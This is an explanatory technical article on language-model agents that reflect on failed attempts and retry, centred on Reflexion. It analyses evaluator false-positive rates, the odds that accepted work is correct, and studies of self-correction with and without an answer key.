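# Self-generated verbal feedback in language-model agents that reflect and retry

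## How a reflect-and-retry loop works

A language-model agent uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing a program or finding an object in a simulated house. Some agents make a complete attempt at the task, judge it, write a critique in plain words, and start over using the critique. The best-known version is Reflexion, from 2023. It is appealing because an agent might get better at a task while working on it, without further training.

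Unlike a chatbot that answers once, an agent gets feedback from its surroundings. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent as a system that runs a goal-directed loop with its environment, in which it takes in observations, keeps track of the state, picks an action, acts, and adjusts to the result. The code for this can be very short. In the version that *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes, ordinary software called a harness assembles the text the model reads. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a function, and the harness runs the function and appends the result. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, so by default the model's reply determines when the task ends. Harnesses often add a hard limit too. The sample code from Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*,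 stops after 50 rounds.

All of that is one trial, a complete attempt at a task from a fresh start to a final answer or state. Reflect-and-retry adds a second loop around the trial.

### From one trial to the next

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divide the outer loop among three roles. The actor attempts the task. The evaluator examines the trial and returns a verdict, pass or fail. If the verdict is fail, a language model reads the record of the trial and writes a reflection, a short text on what went wrong and what to do next time. The reflection goes into a memory, the harness resets the environment, and the actor begins again with the memory added to its instructions. In outline:

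```
memory = empty list
repeat up to max_trials times:
    reset the environment
    trial   = actor(task, memory)
    verdict = evaluator(task, trial)
    if verdict is PASS:
        return trial                  # stop: work accepted
    reflection = reflect(task, trial, verdict, memory)
    add reflection to memory
    keep only the newest k entries    # k is usually 1 to 3
return "unfinished"                   # stop: no trial passed
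```

The loop ends when the evaluator passes a trial or the trials run out, with no separate check that a passed trial is correct. Researchers check that afterwards against the benchmark's answer key. In some experiments the evaluator is the answer key, so any trial it passes is correct. An agent in ordinary use has no answer key, so it can stop at a wrong answer that its evaluator passed.

Shinn and colleagues keep only one to three reflections in memory, to stay within the amount of text their models could read at once. In their household tasks, the full record of a trial serves as working memory during that trial, but only the reflections carry over after the reset. In their programming tasks, the actor also gets its previous code and the test results. The loop doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls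 the mechanism "just a text file of self-critiques", which is roughly accurate because deleting the file would return the agent to its starting state.

In an example from the Reflexion paper, an agent in a text-only simulated house must examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial, it finds both objects on desk 1, picks up the mug, and then goes to desk 2, where it tries twice to use a lamp that isn't there. The trial fails. In its reflection, the agent notes that the lamp is on desk 1 but, slightly oddly, attributes the failure to the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, even though it had already found both. In the second trial, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp, and succeeds.

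The agent succeeded on the retry even though it took the mug first again. It had failed earlier because it walked away from the lamp, not because of the order. The reflection's note about where the lamp stood most likely helped, and its explanation of the failure was irrelevant. A reflection can therefore lead to a success even if it gets the cause of the failure wrong, so a later success is weak evidence that the explanation was true.

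### Verdict and diagnosis

Self-generated feedback can do two jobs in this loop. It can give a verdict on whether the task is finished, and it can diagnose why the trial failed. Descriptions of "self-reflection" tend to treat these as one ability, yet an agent may be good at one and bad at the other. The verdict is a single yes or no, but to diagnose a failure the agent has to pick out the step that caused it, perhaps from dozens, and propose a better one. Shinn and colleagues recognise this as the credit assignment problem, an old difficulty in machine learning. *Honest Lying* (2026) points out that Reflexion assumes the diagnosis names the true cause, and reports that this assumption fails systematically when the agent learns only "pass" or "fail" about a task with many steps.

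Either job can fall to the agent or to something outside it. That yields four kinds of loop:

- Verdict and diagnosis both from the agent: in Self-Refine, as the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes it, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it.
- Verdict from outside, diagnosis from the agent: when Reflexion answers questions about Wikipedia articles, a comparison with the answer key marks the answer wrong, and the model writes down why it thinks it went wrong.
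- Verdict from the agent, diagnosis from outside: in a run that Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, reproduce, the compiler for the proof language Coq prints the faulty line and the two terms that do not match, but the agent alone settles that the repaired proof completes the task.
- Verdict and diagnosis both from outside: in Self-Debugging, as Shinn and colleagues describe it, the benchmark's own tests reject a program and the output of the failed run guides the revision.

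Many programming agents write their own tests and then run them, which combines the agent's judgment with external evidence. Running the tests produces real results, such as a crash, but the agent chose what to test. If it misunderstood the task, the same mistake can appear in both the program and the tests. It is safest to treat a pass on self-written tests as the agent's own judgment, supported by some real evidence.

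A separate verifier raises a similar doubt when it runs on the same model as the agent, as it does in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026). In that system, when the agent tries to finish without a certificate from the verifier, the harness sends it back to work, at most three times for each final claim. The verifier works apart from the agent and returns refutations as well as verdicts, so the design places both judging and feedback outside the agent. But two copies of one model may share blind spots, and whether they do has to be measured, since the design alone can't show it.

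### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

An evaluator can pass a failed trial (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). A false positive ends the loop, and the agent submits wrong work as finished. After a false negative, the agent keeps working, and this usually leads to an extra trial and a reflection that explains a failure that never happened. Shinn and colleagues preferred false negatives because an agent that sees a faulty test fail may still notice that the test is at fault and keep its code.

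Suppose an agent makes 1,000 first attempts and gets 300 of them right. Its evaluator passes 90% of the correct attempts and 39% of the failed ones. These numbers are illustrative, but they are close to the averages Luo and colleagues measured for ten command-line agents.

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trials | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Failed trials | 273 | 427 | 700 |
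| Total | 543 | 457 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of failed trials that the evaluator passes, which is 273 of 700, or 39%. Those same 273 trials make up 50% of the 543 trials it passed, and this is the wrong share of passes. The miss rate is useful to someone considering buying the evaluator, but someone deciding whether to trust a piece of work marked "done" needs the wrong share of passes.

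An evaluator's miss rate, the share of failed trials it passes, can differ widely from the share of its passes that are wrong. If the same evaluator judges a stronger agent that gets 800 of its 1,000 first attempts right, it passes 720 correct trials and 78 failed ones. Its miss rate is still 39%, but the wrong share of its passes drops to 10% because there are fewer failed trials to miss.

Published figures often omit the denominator, but *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) gives the counts. Its loop stops as soon as an answer passes a set of public tests, and a separate set of final tests determines whether the answer is correct. For a model called Ornith, 25 of the 69 accepted answers failed the final tests, so the wrong share of passes was 36%. All 39 rejected answers also failed, so the public tests missed 25 of 64 wrong answers, a miss rate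 of 39%. The two rates are close here, which is probably how people come to confuse them. In the Reflexion paper, the "FP" (false positive) column gives the wrong share of passes, and a reader who takes it for a miss rate will misjudge the tests.

### What acceptance is worth

The arithmetic in the table fits in one formula. Let p be the chance that a trial is correct, a the chance that the evaluator accepts correct work, and b the chance that it accepts failed work, which is the miss rate. Accepted work is correct with probability

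$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

The share of accepted trials that are correct is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), where p is the chance that a trial is correct, a is the chance that a correct trial is accepted, and b is the chance that a wrong one is accepted. With p = 0.30, a = 0.90 and b = 0.39, this share is 0.270 / 0.543, or about 50%. Cutting b to 0.05 without changing the agent raises it to 0.270 / 0.305, or about 89%.

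The odds that a trial is correct are 3 to 7 before the evaluator checks it. Acceptance multiplies those odds by a/b, where a is the probability that the evaluator accepts a correct trial and b is the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.39, the ratio is 2.3, which brings the odds to roughly even. If b falls to 0.05, the ratio is 18 and the odds rise to almost 8 to 1. An evaluator that accepts every trial has a ratio of 1, so its acceptance leaves the odds unchanged.

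A miss rate near 0.05 is attainable, but the agent has to retry more often. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compared two ways of checking what web agents had done, on 36 successful and 99 failed end states. Checking programs that a model had written in advance accepted 3.5% of the failed states and 77.8% of the successful ones, while the model's direct judgments accepted 31.7% and 98.6%. With p = 0.30 in the formula, accepted work is correct about 91% of the time with the programs and 57% with the judgments. The programs would accept only about one trial in four, compared with about one in two for the judgments.

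### What retrying can buy

More retries do not cancel out the evaluator's errors. Suppose the trials are independent, so that p, a and b stay the same regardless of earlier results, and the loop runs until the evaluator accepts a trial. The accepted trial is correct with the probability given by the formula. Final accuracy is therefore about 50% in the first example and 89% in the second, whether the evaluator accepts trial 1 or trial 40.

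Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove this result for retrying until acceptance. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the version with a limit on the number of trials. Write s for the chance that the evaluator accepts any one trial, right or wrong, so that s = pa + (1−p)b. With at most N trials, the share of tasks that end in correct, accepted work is

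$$\frac{pa}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

which is the formula from before times the chance that the evaluator accepts anything at all. For the two illustrative evaluators:

| Trials allowed | b = 0.39 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 45% | 59% |
| 5 | 49% | 74% |
| 10 | 50% | 86% |
| No limit | 50% | 89% |

Allowing more trials leaves fewer tasks unfinished, but it does not make the work the evaluator accepts more reliable. The evaluators look identical after a single trial, and differences appear only as the agent keeps retrying. With the careless evaluator, nearly all the benefit of retrying comes by the fifth trial.

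The assumption that attempts are independent and tasks are equally hard is false for most real collections of tasks. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten independent tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of problems. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Zhao and colleagues also found that error rates varied sharply from one point in a task to another, so a single pooled rate did not describe their data.

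Uneven task difficulty lowers accuracy further. If an agent solves half its tasks 60% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is still 0.30. But with unlimited retries, the evaluator eventually accepts a wrong answer on every impossible task. Overall accuracy is then 39% with b = 0.39 and 48% with b = 0.05, compared with 50% and 89% when all tasks are equally difficult. A strict limit on trials reduces these wrong acceptances. With b = 0.05 and three trials, the evaluator accepts a wrong answer on about 14% of the impossible tasks, and the agent returns the rest as unfinished.

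Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in code generation. Easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, and false positives become more common among the hard tasks that remain. When they penalized a false positive four times as much as they rewarded a correct answer, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even with no penalty for computing time.

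All of this describes plain retry, where the agent carries nothing over from one trial to the next. A reflection makes later trials depend on earlier ones, with the aim of making them more likely to succeed. Suppose reflections raise the chance of success, p, from 0.30 to 0.50 on every trial after the first, while the evaluator still accepts 90% of correct attempts (a = 0.90) and 39% of wrong ones (b = 0.39). Final accuracy with unlimited trials then rises from 50% to 59%. A reflection that leaves p unchanged doesn't improve accuracy, however sensible it reads, unless it changes the mistakes into ones that the evaluator catches more easily. A reflection that misleads the actor lowers p and makes the loop less accurate than plain retry.

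Detecting wrong answers accurately does not guarantee better retries. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of a model's 1,319 answers as suspect, and 473 of those were wrong. The model then retried all 540. It corrected 58 of the wrong answers but spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones, for a net gain of eight correct answers.

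## The original Reflexion experiments and their false positives

Shinn and colleagues presented Reflexion at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023. They tested it on household tasks, questions about Wikipedia articles and programming problems, using models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The evaluators matter more, because they differed between domains. In the household tasks, a simulator reported whether the task was done, and answers to the Wikipedia questions were checked against an answer key. In programming, the agent ran tests it had written itself, so only there could the loop easily accept a failed trial.

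### Household tasks

The household tasks come from ALFWorld, the text-only simulated house in which the agent walked away from the desk lamp. Shinn and colleagues used 134 tasks of six types, such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato in the fridge. After every action, their code checked the simulator and ended the trial if the task was complete. The agent never had to decide that it was finished, so it could not stop too early.

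A stuck agent can carry on indefinitely, so the researchers also wrote a rule for giving up on a trial. An early version of the paper states it as

$$h = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{repeat} > \Omega \\ 1 & \text{if } t > \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here "repeat" is the number of cycles in which the agent takes the same action and gets the same response, and t is the number of actions so far. The researchers set both limits by hand, allowing 30 actions. When h reaches 1, the trial ends as a failure and the model writes a reflection. This rule can cut off a trial that was about to succeed, but it can't count a failed trial as a success.

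On the first trial, the agent solved 63% of the 134 tasks, or about 84. The researchers then compared plain retry with retry after reflection. Plain retry raised the success rate to 75%, while reflection let the agent solve 130 tasks within 12 trials. Of the roughly 50 tasks the agent failed at first, it recovered about 16 with plain retry and about 46 with reflection. On the task with the mug and the lamp, it needed six trials with plain retry and two with reflection.

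That is a big gap, and the comparison is fair in the main respect, because in the code that Shinn and colleagues released, the baseline is the same program with the memory switched off. Two details make the gap harder to interpret. The researchers ended each run once a further round of trials solved nothing new, so one unlucky round could cut the plain retries short. The model also saw two example failures before it reflected, each paired with an ideal reflection, so the researchers supplied part of the guidance. They also published the logs of all their runs, and *Honest Lying* later searched the household logs for false explanations.

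### Questions about Wikipedia

HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase within an article, and submit an answer. The evaluator passed an answer only if it exactly matched the answer key. Shinn and colleagues had also tried a looser comparison by meaning, but it passed some wrong answers and rejected some right ones, and a person had to settle the doubtful cases. Exact matching will hardly ever pass a wrong answer unless the key is wrong, though it may reject a right answer in unexpected wording.

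In the early version of the paper, the agent with reflections correctly answered 32 of 100 questions on the first trial and 54 after seven trials (the abstract gives 51). The agent without reflections began at 34 and did not improve with retries. The final version compares more models and uses two kinds of agent, one that receives the relevant Wikipedia passages and only has to reason about them, and one that has to search for them.

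| Agent | Model | Without reflection | With reflection | Net gain, out of questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the passages | text-davinci-003 | 60% | 77% | 17 of 40 |
| Given the passages | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 71% | 14 of 43 |
| Given the passages | GPT-4 | 68% | 80% | 12 of 32 |
| Searches for itself | text-davinci-003 | 30% | 55% | 25 of 70 |
| Searches for itself | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 38% | 12 of 74 |
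| Searches for itself | GPT-4 | 39% | 51% | 12 of 61 |

The paper labels these scores "pass@1", which usually means the share of problems that a system solves with a single submission. The label is misleading for the runs with reflection, because the agent knew whether each earlier answer had matched the answer key when it tried again.

In one example from the appendix, reflection works as intended. The question asks for a series of battles in the American Revolutionary War, "fought on October 28, 1776 near White Plains". The agent answered with the Battle of White Plains, which did not match the answer key. In its reflection it wrote, "I only provided the name of one battle", and named the New York and New Jersey campaign, which it then gave on the retry as the correct answer. The question is badly worded and the first answer was reasonable, so the agent probably needed the rejection to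 make it reconsider. The agent also resolved in the reflection to include dates and locations in future. It helped that the retry left them out, because they would have made the answer fail the exact match.

In another example, the reflection recommended the same search that had just led to the wrong answer. The question concerns an actor from the 1980 film *Grown-Ups* who also appeared in the television comedy *'Allo 'Allo!*. The agent looked up Gorden Kaye, the star of the comedy, who was not in the film, and answered with the name of his character. The reflection reads in part, "I should have searched the show's main character, Gorden Kaye". On the retry, the agent instead looked up Sam Kelly, who was in the film's cast list, and got the question right. The reflection's complaint about poor searching may have nudged it toward a different search.

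When a question has only two possible answers, learning that one is wrong reveals the other. Asked whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty had been in more bands, the agent chose Doherty, and the evaluator marked this wrong. On the retry, the agent counted seven bands for each man but concluded that Craig had been in more. The evaluator accepted the answer because it matched the answer key, even though the reasoning contradicted itself. An agent without an answer key gets no such hint, and when later researchers removed the key from similar loops, the gains disappeared.

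The released notebooks offer four settings that help separate the effect of the reflection from that of the reasoning record. The agent can retry with nothing from its last attempt, with the full record of its reasoning, with only the reflection, or with both.

### Programming with self-written tests

The programming experiments come closest to ordinary use, because the loop the paper describes runs on the agent's own tests. The model first writes a varied set of tests, each with a description in words. The harness discards any that are not valid code, samples up to six of the rest, and runs the agent's program on them. If the program passes them all, the agent submits it. If it fails any, the model writes a reflection and revises the program, keeping one reflection at a time in memory. Shinn and colleagues argue that this justifies reporting pass@1, since the agent has used only its own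 tests to choose what to submit.

Reflexion used two established Python benchmarks. In HumanEval, the model writes short functions that match a description, while MBPP is a collection of mostly basic programming problems. The researchers also tested versions in Rust, which has a stricter compiler, but translated only the 50 hardest HumanEval problems. The main comparison used GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Reflexion | Wrong share of passes | Correct share of rejections |
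|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

The 91% score on HumanEval became the paper's best-known result. The baseline was 82% in the paper's text but 80% in its tables, so the gain was 9 or 11 points. On a new set of 40 hard LeetCode programming problems, all published after GPT-4's training data ended, the score rose from 7.5% to 15%, or from three problems solved to six.

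On MBPP in Python, Reflexion did worse than a single attempt, which Shinn and colleagues traced to the agent's own tests. Programs that passed those tests were wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. GPT-4 started from about the same score on both benchmarks, and Shinn and colleagues don't explain why the error rates differ so much.

### How many failures the tests let through

A wrong share of 16% may sound tolerable. To see what it did to the final score, one needs to know how many programs passed their own tests, and the paper doesn't report this. The other figures determine it, on the assumption that the error rates describe the programs the agent finally submitted. Let q be the share of MBPP submissions that passed their own tests. Of these, 84% were correct. Of the submissions that failed their own tests, 59% were correct. Overall accuracy was 77%, so

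$$0.84\,q + 0.59\,(1-q) = 0.77$$

which gives q = 0.72. About 72% of the submissions passed, and 16% of those were wrong, which comes to about 12% of all problems. Since the agent got 23% of the problems wrong in total, half of its errors were programs that it had tested and accepted. The same calculation works for the other rows:

| Benchmark | Passed own tests | Wrong but accepted | All wrong submissions | Miss rate |
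|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 86% | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| HumanEval, Rust | 62% | 8% | 32% | 25% |
| MBPP, Python | 72% | 12% | 23% | 50% |
| MBPP, Rust | 73% | 12% | 25% | 47% |

The HumanEval miss rate in the top row is sensitive to rounding, and is about 13% when calculated from the more exact wrong share of 1.4%. With either figure, the tests caught most of the wrong HumanEval programs but only half of the wrong MBPP programs.

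The reported rates might describe first drafts rather than final submissions, as assumed above. Shinn and colleagues define the false positive rate as the chance that "a submission" fails although it passes all the unit tests, which suggests final submissions. The Rust figures for HumanEval fit both readings equally well, since they could come from 31 passes with 4 wrong among final programs or from 23 passes with 3 wrong among first drafts. The conclusion about MBPP holds either way. If the rates describe first drafts, then 84% of the drafts passed the unit tests, and about 13% of all problems ended at that stage with a wrong program, which would account for more than half of the final errors.

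A pass on MBPP was therefore weak evidence that a program was correct. By the acceptance formula, it multiplied the odds of correctness by about 1.6. On HumanEval, a pass multiplied them by 7 to 10, depending on the rounding.

Even on HumanEval, the share of passing programs that were wrong was probably higher than the reported 1.4%, and perhaps much higher, because the benchmark has few official tests too. The *EvalPlus Poster* reports that HumanEval's 164 problems have an average of 9.6 tests each, and at least one has a single test. The poster presents an enlarged version, HumanEval+, with about 764 tests per problem. Nearly all of the 26 models evaluated on it scored lower than on the original, by as much as 23.1%. A program that fails only on unusual inputs could pass both the agent's six tests and the official ones, and Shinn and colleagues would have counted it as correct.

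### Correct programs that fail their own tests

Shinn and colleagues preferred false negatives to false positives because the agent may notice that a test is faulty and keep its code. This is reasonable, but false positives can't explain why the MBPP score fell. When a wrong first draft passes the agent's tests, the agent submits it, and the result is the same as without the loop. The score can fall below that of a single attempt only if the agent breaks correct drafts, and it only revises drafts that its tests reject. With a first-draft accuracy of 80% and a final accuracy of 77%, it must have broken correct programs on at least 3% of the problems, plus one more for every wrong program it repaired. Part of the drop may be chance if the single attempts and the loop's first drafts came from separate runs, and the rest is damage from false negatives.

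On MBPP, 59% of the Python submissions that failed the agent's own tests were in fact correct. This partly supports the Reflexion paper, since it shows that an agent could end up with correct code despite a failing test, but it also means that most rejections were wrong.

Newer models also had difficulty writing correct tests. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write ten tests for each problem, and checked the tests against the benchmarks' reference solutions. On HumanEval, 85% to 90% of the tests had the right expected output. But one bad test is enough to reject a correct program, and only 44% to 59% of the test suites were entirely correct. The suites for MBPP were about equally reliable. If GPT-4's tests in 2023 were also about as reliable on MBPP as on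 HumanEval, incorrect tests are not the main reason false positives were so much more common on MBPP. Tests that were correct but too easy would be a better explanation.

Chen and colleagues then let the models repair their programs using these tests, without a separate reflection step. On HumanEval+, all four models ended up below their starting scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 89.0% to 79.3% after two rounds in which it saw the details of each failed test, and to 86.6% when it learned only that its program had failed. With good feedback, one would expect more detail to help. A wrong expected output seems to do more harm than a bare "fail", presumably because the model changes its program to produce that output.

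Repair worked better on harder problems, largely because most first drafts were wrong and so most rejections were correct, rather than because the tests were better. On medium-difficulty competition problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o solved 33.1% at first and 40.0% after two rounds of repair with only pass/fail verdicts as feedback. The preference for false negatives is easier to defend on these problems than on MBPP, where four out of five first drafts were already correct.

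Chen and colleagues also tried withholding the verdict. They showed the model how the variables changed while the program ran on a test input, and let it judge whether anything was wrong. GPT-4o's score on HumanEval+ rose from 87.8% to 88.4% after two rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 87.2%. These changes are small, but they suggest that running the code supplied useful evidence and that the expected outputs, which the model had made up, caused much of the harm.

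### Removing the tests or the reflection

Either the tests or the written reflections could have produced the reported gains. To separate their effects, Shinn and colleagues removed one component at a time on the 50 hard HumanEval problems in Rust.

| Version | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% | 30 |
| Reflection without tests | 52% | 26 |
| Tests without reflection | 60% | 30 |
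| Tests and reflection | 68% | 34 |

Without tests, the agent did worse than if it had submitted its first draft. It could not tell whether a program was already correct, so it could not stop early, and the researchers report that it went on to make harmful edits. Removing the tests took away both the signal that ends the loop and the evidence about what went wrong. An agent with some other way of knowing when to stop might have had a smaller drop in performance.

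With tests but no reflection, the agent did no better than a single attempt. The tests and the Rust compiler caught errors, but the agent's revisions did not fix them. The score improved only when the agent used both tests and reflection. Shinn and colleagues concluded that trial-and-error debugging without an explanation in words is ineffective on harder programming tasks.

That is a lot to conclude from 50 problems, since each step of 8 points is only four problems. In the best case for reflection, adding it to the tests rescued four problems and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to be a rescue or a loss, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight. Had reflection rescued six and spoiled two, the evidence would be even weaker. The evidence for the effect of the tests is stronger. Among the versions with reflection, adding tests raised the number of solved problems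 from 26 to 34, and eight changes would all go in the same direction by chance only one time in 128.

The best-supported result of the ablation concerns the evaluator. The written explanation may also help, and the household results make that more plausible, but the programming evidence for it is a difference of only four Rust problems.

### Where reflection added nothing

Two experiments in the appendix were unsuccessful. One used WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They argue that the store's search engine handles ambiguous language poorly, so the agent needed to try very different queries but didn't. They contrast this with ALFWorld, where the agent's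 observations show which actions it can take, and with Wikipedia, where searches can be less precise.

In the simulated house, a failed trial usually gives the agent something useful to record, such as where the lamp is. A failed search in a store may show only that one query didn't work, which leaves the agent little to pass on to its next trial.

The other failure involved a weaker model. The open model starchat-beta averaged 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion. Its scores varied by only about half a percentage point over eight runs, so noise was not hiding a gain. Shinn and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to self-correct emerges only in stronger, larger models.

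Their own results on HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions, complicate this. The oldest of the three models, text-davinci-003, gained the most from reflection. When the models had to search for themselves, text-davinci-003 gained 25 questions and GPT-4 gained 12. The older model had missed more questions to begin with, but it also recovered a larger fraction of them. However, an answer key judged every HotpotQA answer, whereas starchat-beta had to write its own tests. A model that solves only a quarter of the problems may well write tests too poor to guide a repair, even if it could use a reliable verdict, so the starchat-beta experiment can't separate poor reflection from poor testing.

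## What happens when the answer key is taken away

In Reflexion's runs on HotpotQA, an answer key determined when the agent stopped. Two later experiments replaced that kind of signal with a model's judgment. In one, models reviewed their own answers to written questions and scored no better than before, and often worse. In the other, a separate model judged an agent's work from the web page where it finished. This helped the agent complete more tasks, though fewer than with the benchmark's official grader.

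### One critique, two stopping rules

The first experiment, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), used a three-step prompt. The model answers a question, reviews its answer and writes feedback, then answers again with the feedback in view. The last two steps make one round, and the researchers allowed at most two. The model revises within one conversation, without the fresh start a Reflexion agent gets.

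They ran this prompt under two stopping rules. Under the first, they stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. Under the second, they used the key only for scoring, so the model had to decide whether to keep its previous answer, which it could do only by repeating it.

The tests included the same 100 HotpotQA questions that Reflexion had used, but the models now answered from memory, without Wikipedia articles. The other two benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question.

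| Model and benchmark | First answer | Key decides when to stop | Model decides, one round | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
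| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

Scores rose in every row with the answer key and fell in every row without it. Some of the falls are too small to mean much, so the evidence that self-review failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. GPT-4's drop on HotpotQA is a net loss of six questions, and Huang and colleagues left that benchmark out of their analysis of changed answers because the sample was so small. They tested GPT-4 on only 200 GSM8K problems, but its drop there from 191 correct to 178 is harder to attribute to chance.

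The wording of the prompt also matters. On GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, the prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems. Huang and colleagues tried three other wordings on GPT-4-Turbo. The gentlest, which only asked the model to verify its answer and explain, cut the loss on GSM8K to half a point, from 91.5% to 91.0%. None of the three produced a gain. With every wording, Llama-2, a weaker open model, fell from 62% to 41.5% or lower after two rounds.

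### How the key protects correct answers

In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and the question is how much he spends on them over 30 days if they are sold at four for $5.00. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. On review, it wrote that it had made a mistake, recalculated his daily spending as $2.50, and then multiplied that by the 15 packs he needs instead of the 30 days, which gave $37.50. The first stopping rule would have prevented this error by ending the process at $75, before the model wrote a critique.

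The key's contribution is easy to write down. Let p be the share of answers that are correct at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of correct answers that it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the change in accuracy from one round of revision as

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,h$$

The key removes the second term. With it, accuracy can't fall, however bad the critiques are, and any lucky change counts as a gain.

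On CommonSenseQA, a program that ignored the question and picked at random among the options the key hadn't yet ruled out would correct half of the wrong answers in two rounds. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, it would reach about 88%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by writing critiques. It would reach 91% from GPT-4's first answers, well above the 85.5% that GPT-4 actually reached. Gains made with the key are therefore poor evidence that the critiques contain anything useful.

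HotpotQA answers are free text, so random guessing would achieve little, but the key still helps by protecting correct answers from revision. Without it, GPT-4 must have changed at least six of its 49 correct answers to wrong ones. If it also fixed ten wrong answers, as it did with the key, then it spoiled 16 correct ones.

Without an answer key, a model that is usually right has little to gain from revising every answer. Revision raises accuracy only if r/h is greater than p/(1 − p), where r is the probability of repairing a wrong answer, h is the probability of spoiling a correct one, and p is the accuracy before revision. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, p/(1 − p) is 21, so r would have to be more than 21 times h.

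Huang and colleagues blame the losses on the models' inability to judge their own reasoning. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed one, it more often made a correct answer wrong than the reverse. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* by measuring error-finding and correction separately. They asked five models to name the first wrong step in worked solutions to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9%, whereas human annotators with no special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly. When the researchers supplied the mistake's location, accuracy rose on all five tasks.

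Later results fit this less well. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong answers to mathematics problems as wrong, yet it corrected 43 of the 148 when asked to revise. When told which step was wrong, it corrected only 19. A DeepSeek model recognised 17 of its 30 wrong answers as wrong. It corrected 5 without the hint and 8 with it. A model can evidently correct an answer it doesn't recognise as wrong, perhaps just by working through the problem again, and pointing out the error does not always help.

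Requiring the model to reject an answer before revising it would protect more correct answers, but it can also keep the model from reflecting at all. When *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) ran Reflexion this way, the smaller model never rejected an answer, so it never wrote a reflection. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026), GPT-4o accepted its first answer on more than 85% of questions in every dataset.

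### What has changed with newer models

Newer models do better in some settings than those in the 2023 paper. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used the three-step prompt, without a key, on two hard benchmarks, BBEH (a collection of reasoning tasks) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Most scores rose. On BBEH's open-ended questions, DeepSeek V3.1 went from 35.3% to 47.0% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 80.9% to 82.3%. The researchers chose tasks where they expected revision to help, so these results don't overturn the earlier ones, but they do show that models can sometimes improve their answers unaided.

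The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are less impressive than they look. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about three quarters of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it had so few correct answers to lose. From a start that low, even picking new options at random could raise the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of all questions and changed correct answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, for a final score of 35.4%. If an answer key had stopped it from changing correct answers, the same corrections would have raised its score to 44.7%, a gain of 10.6 percentage points instead of 1.3.

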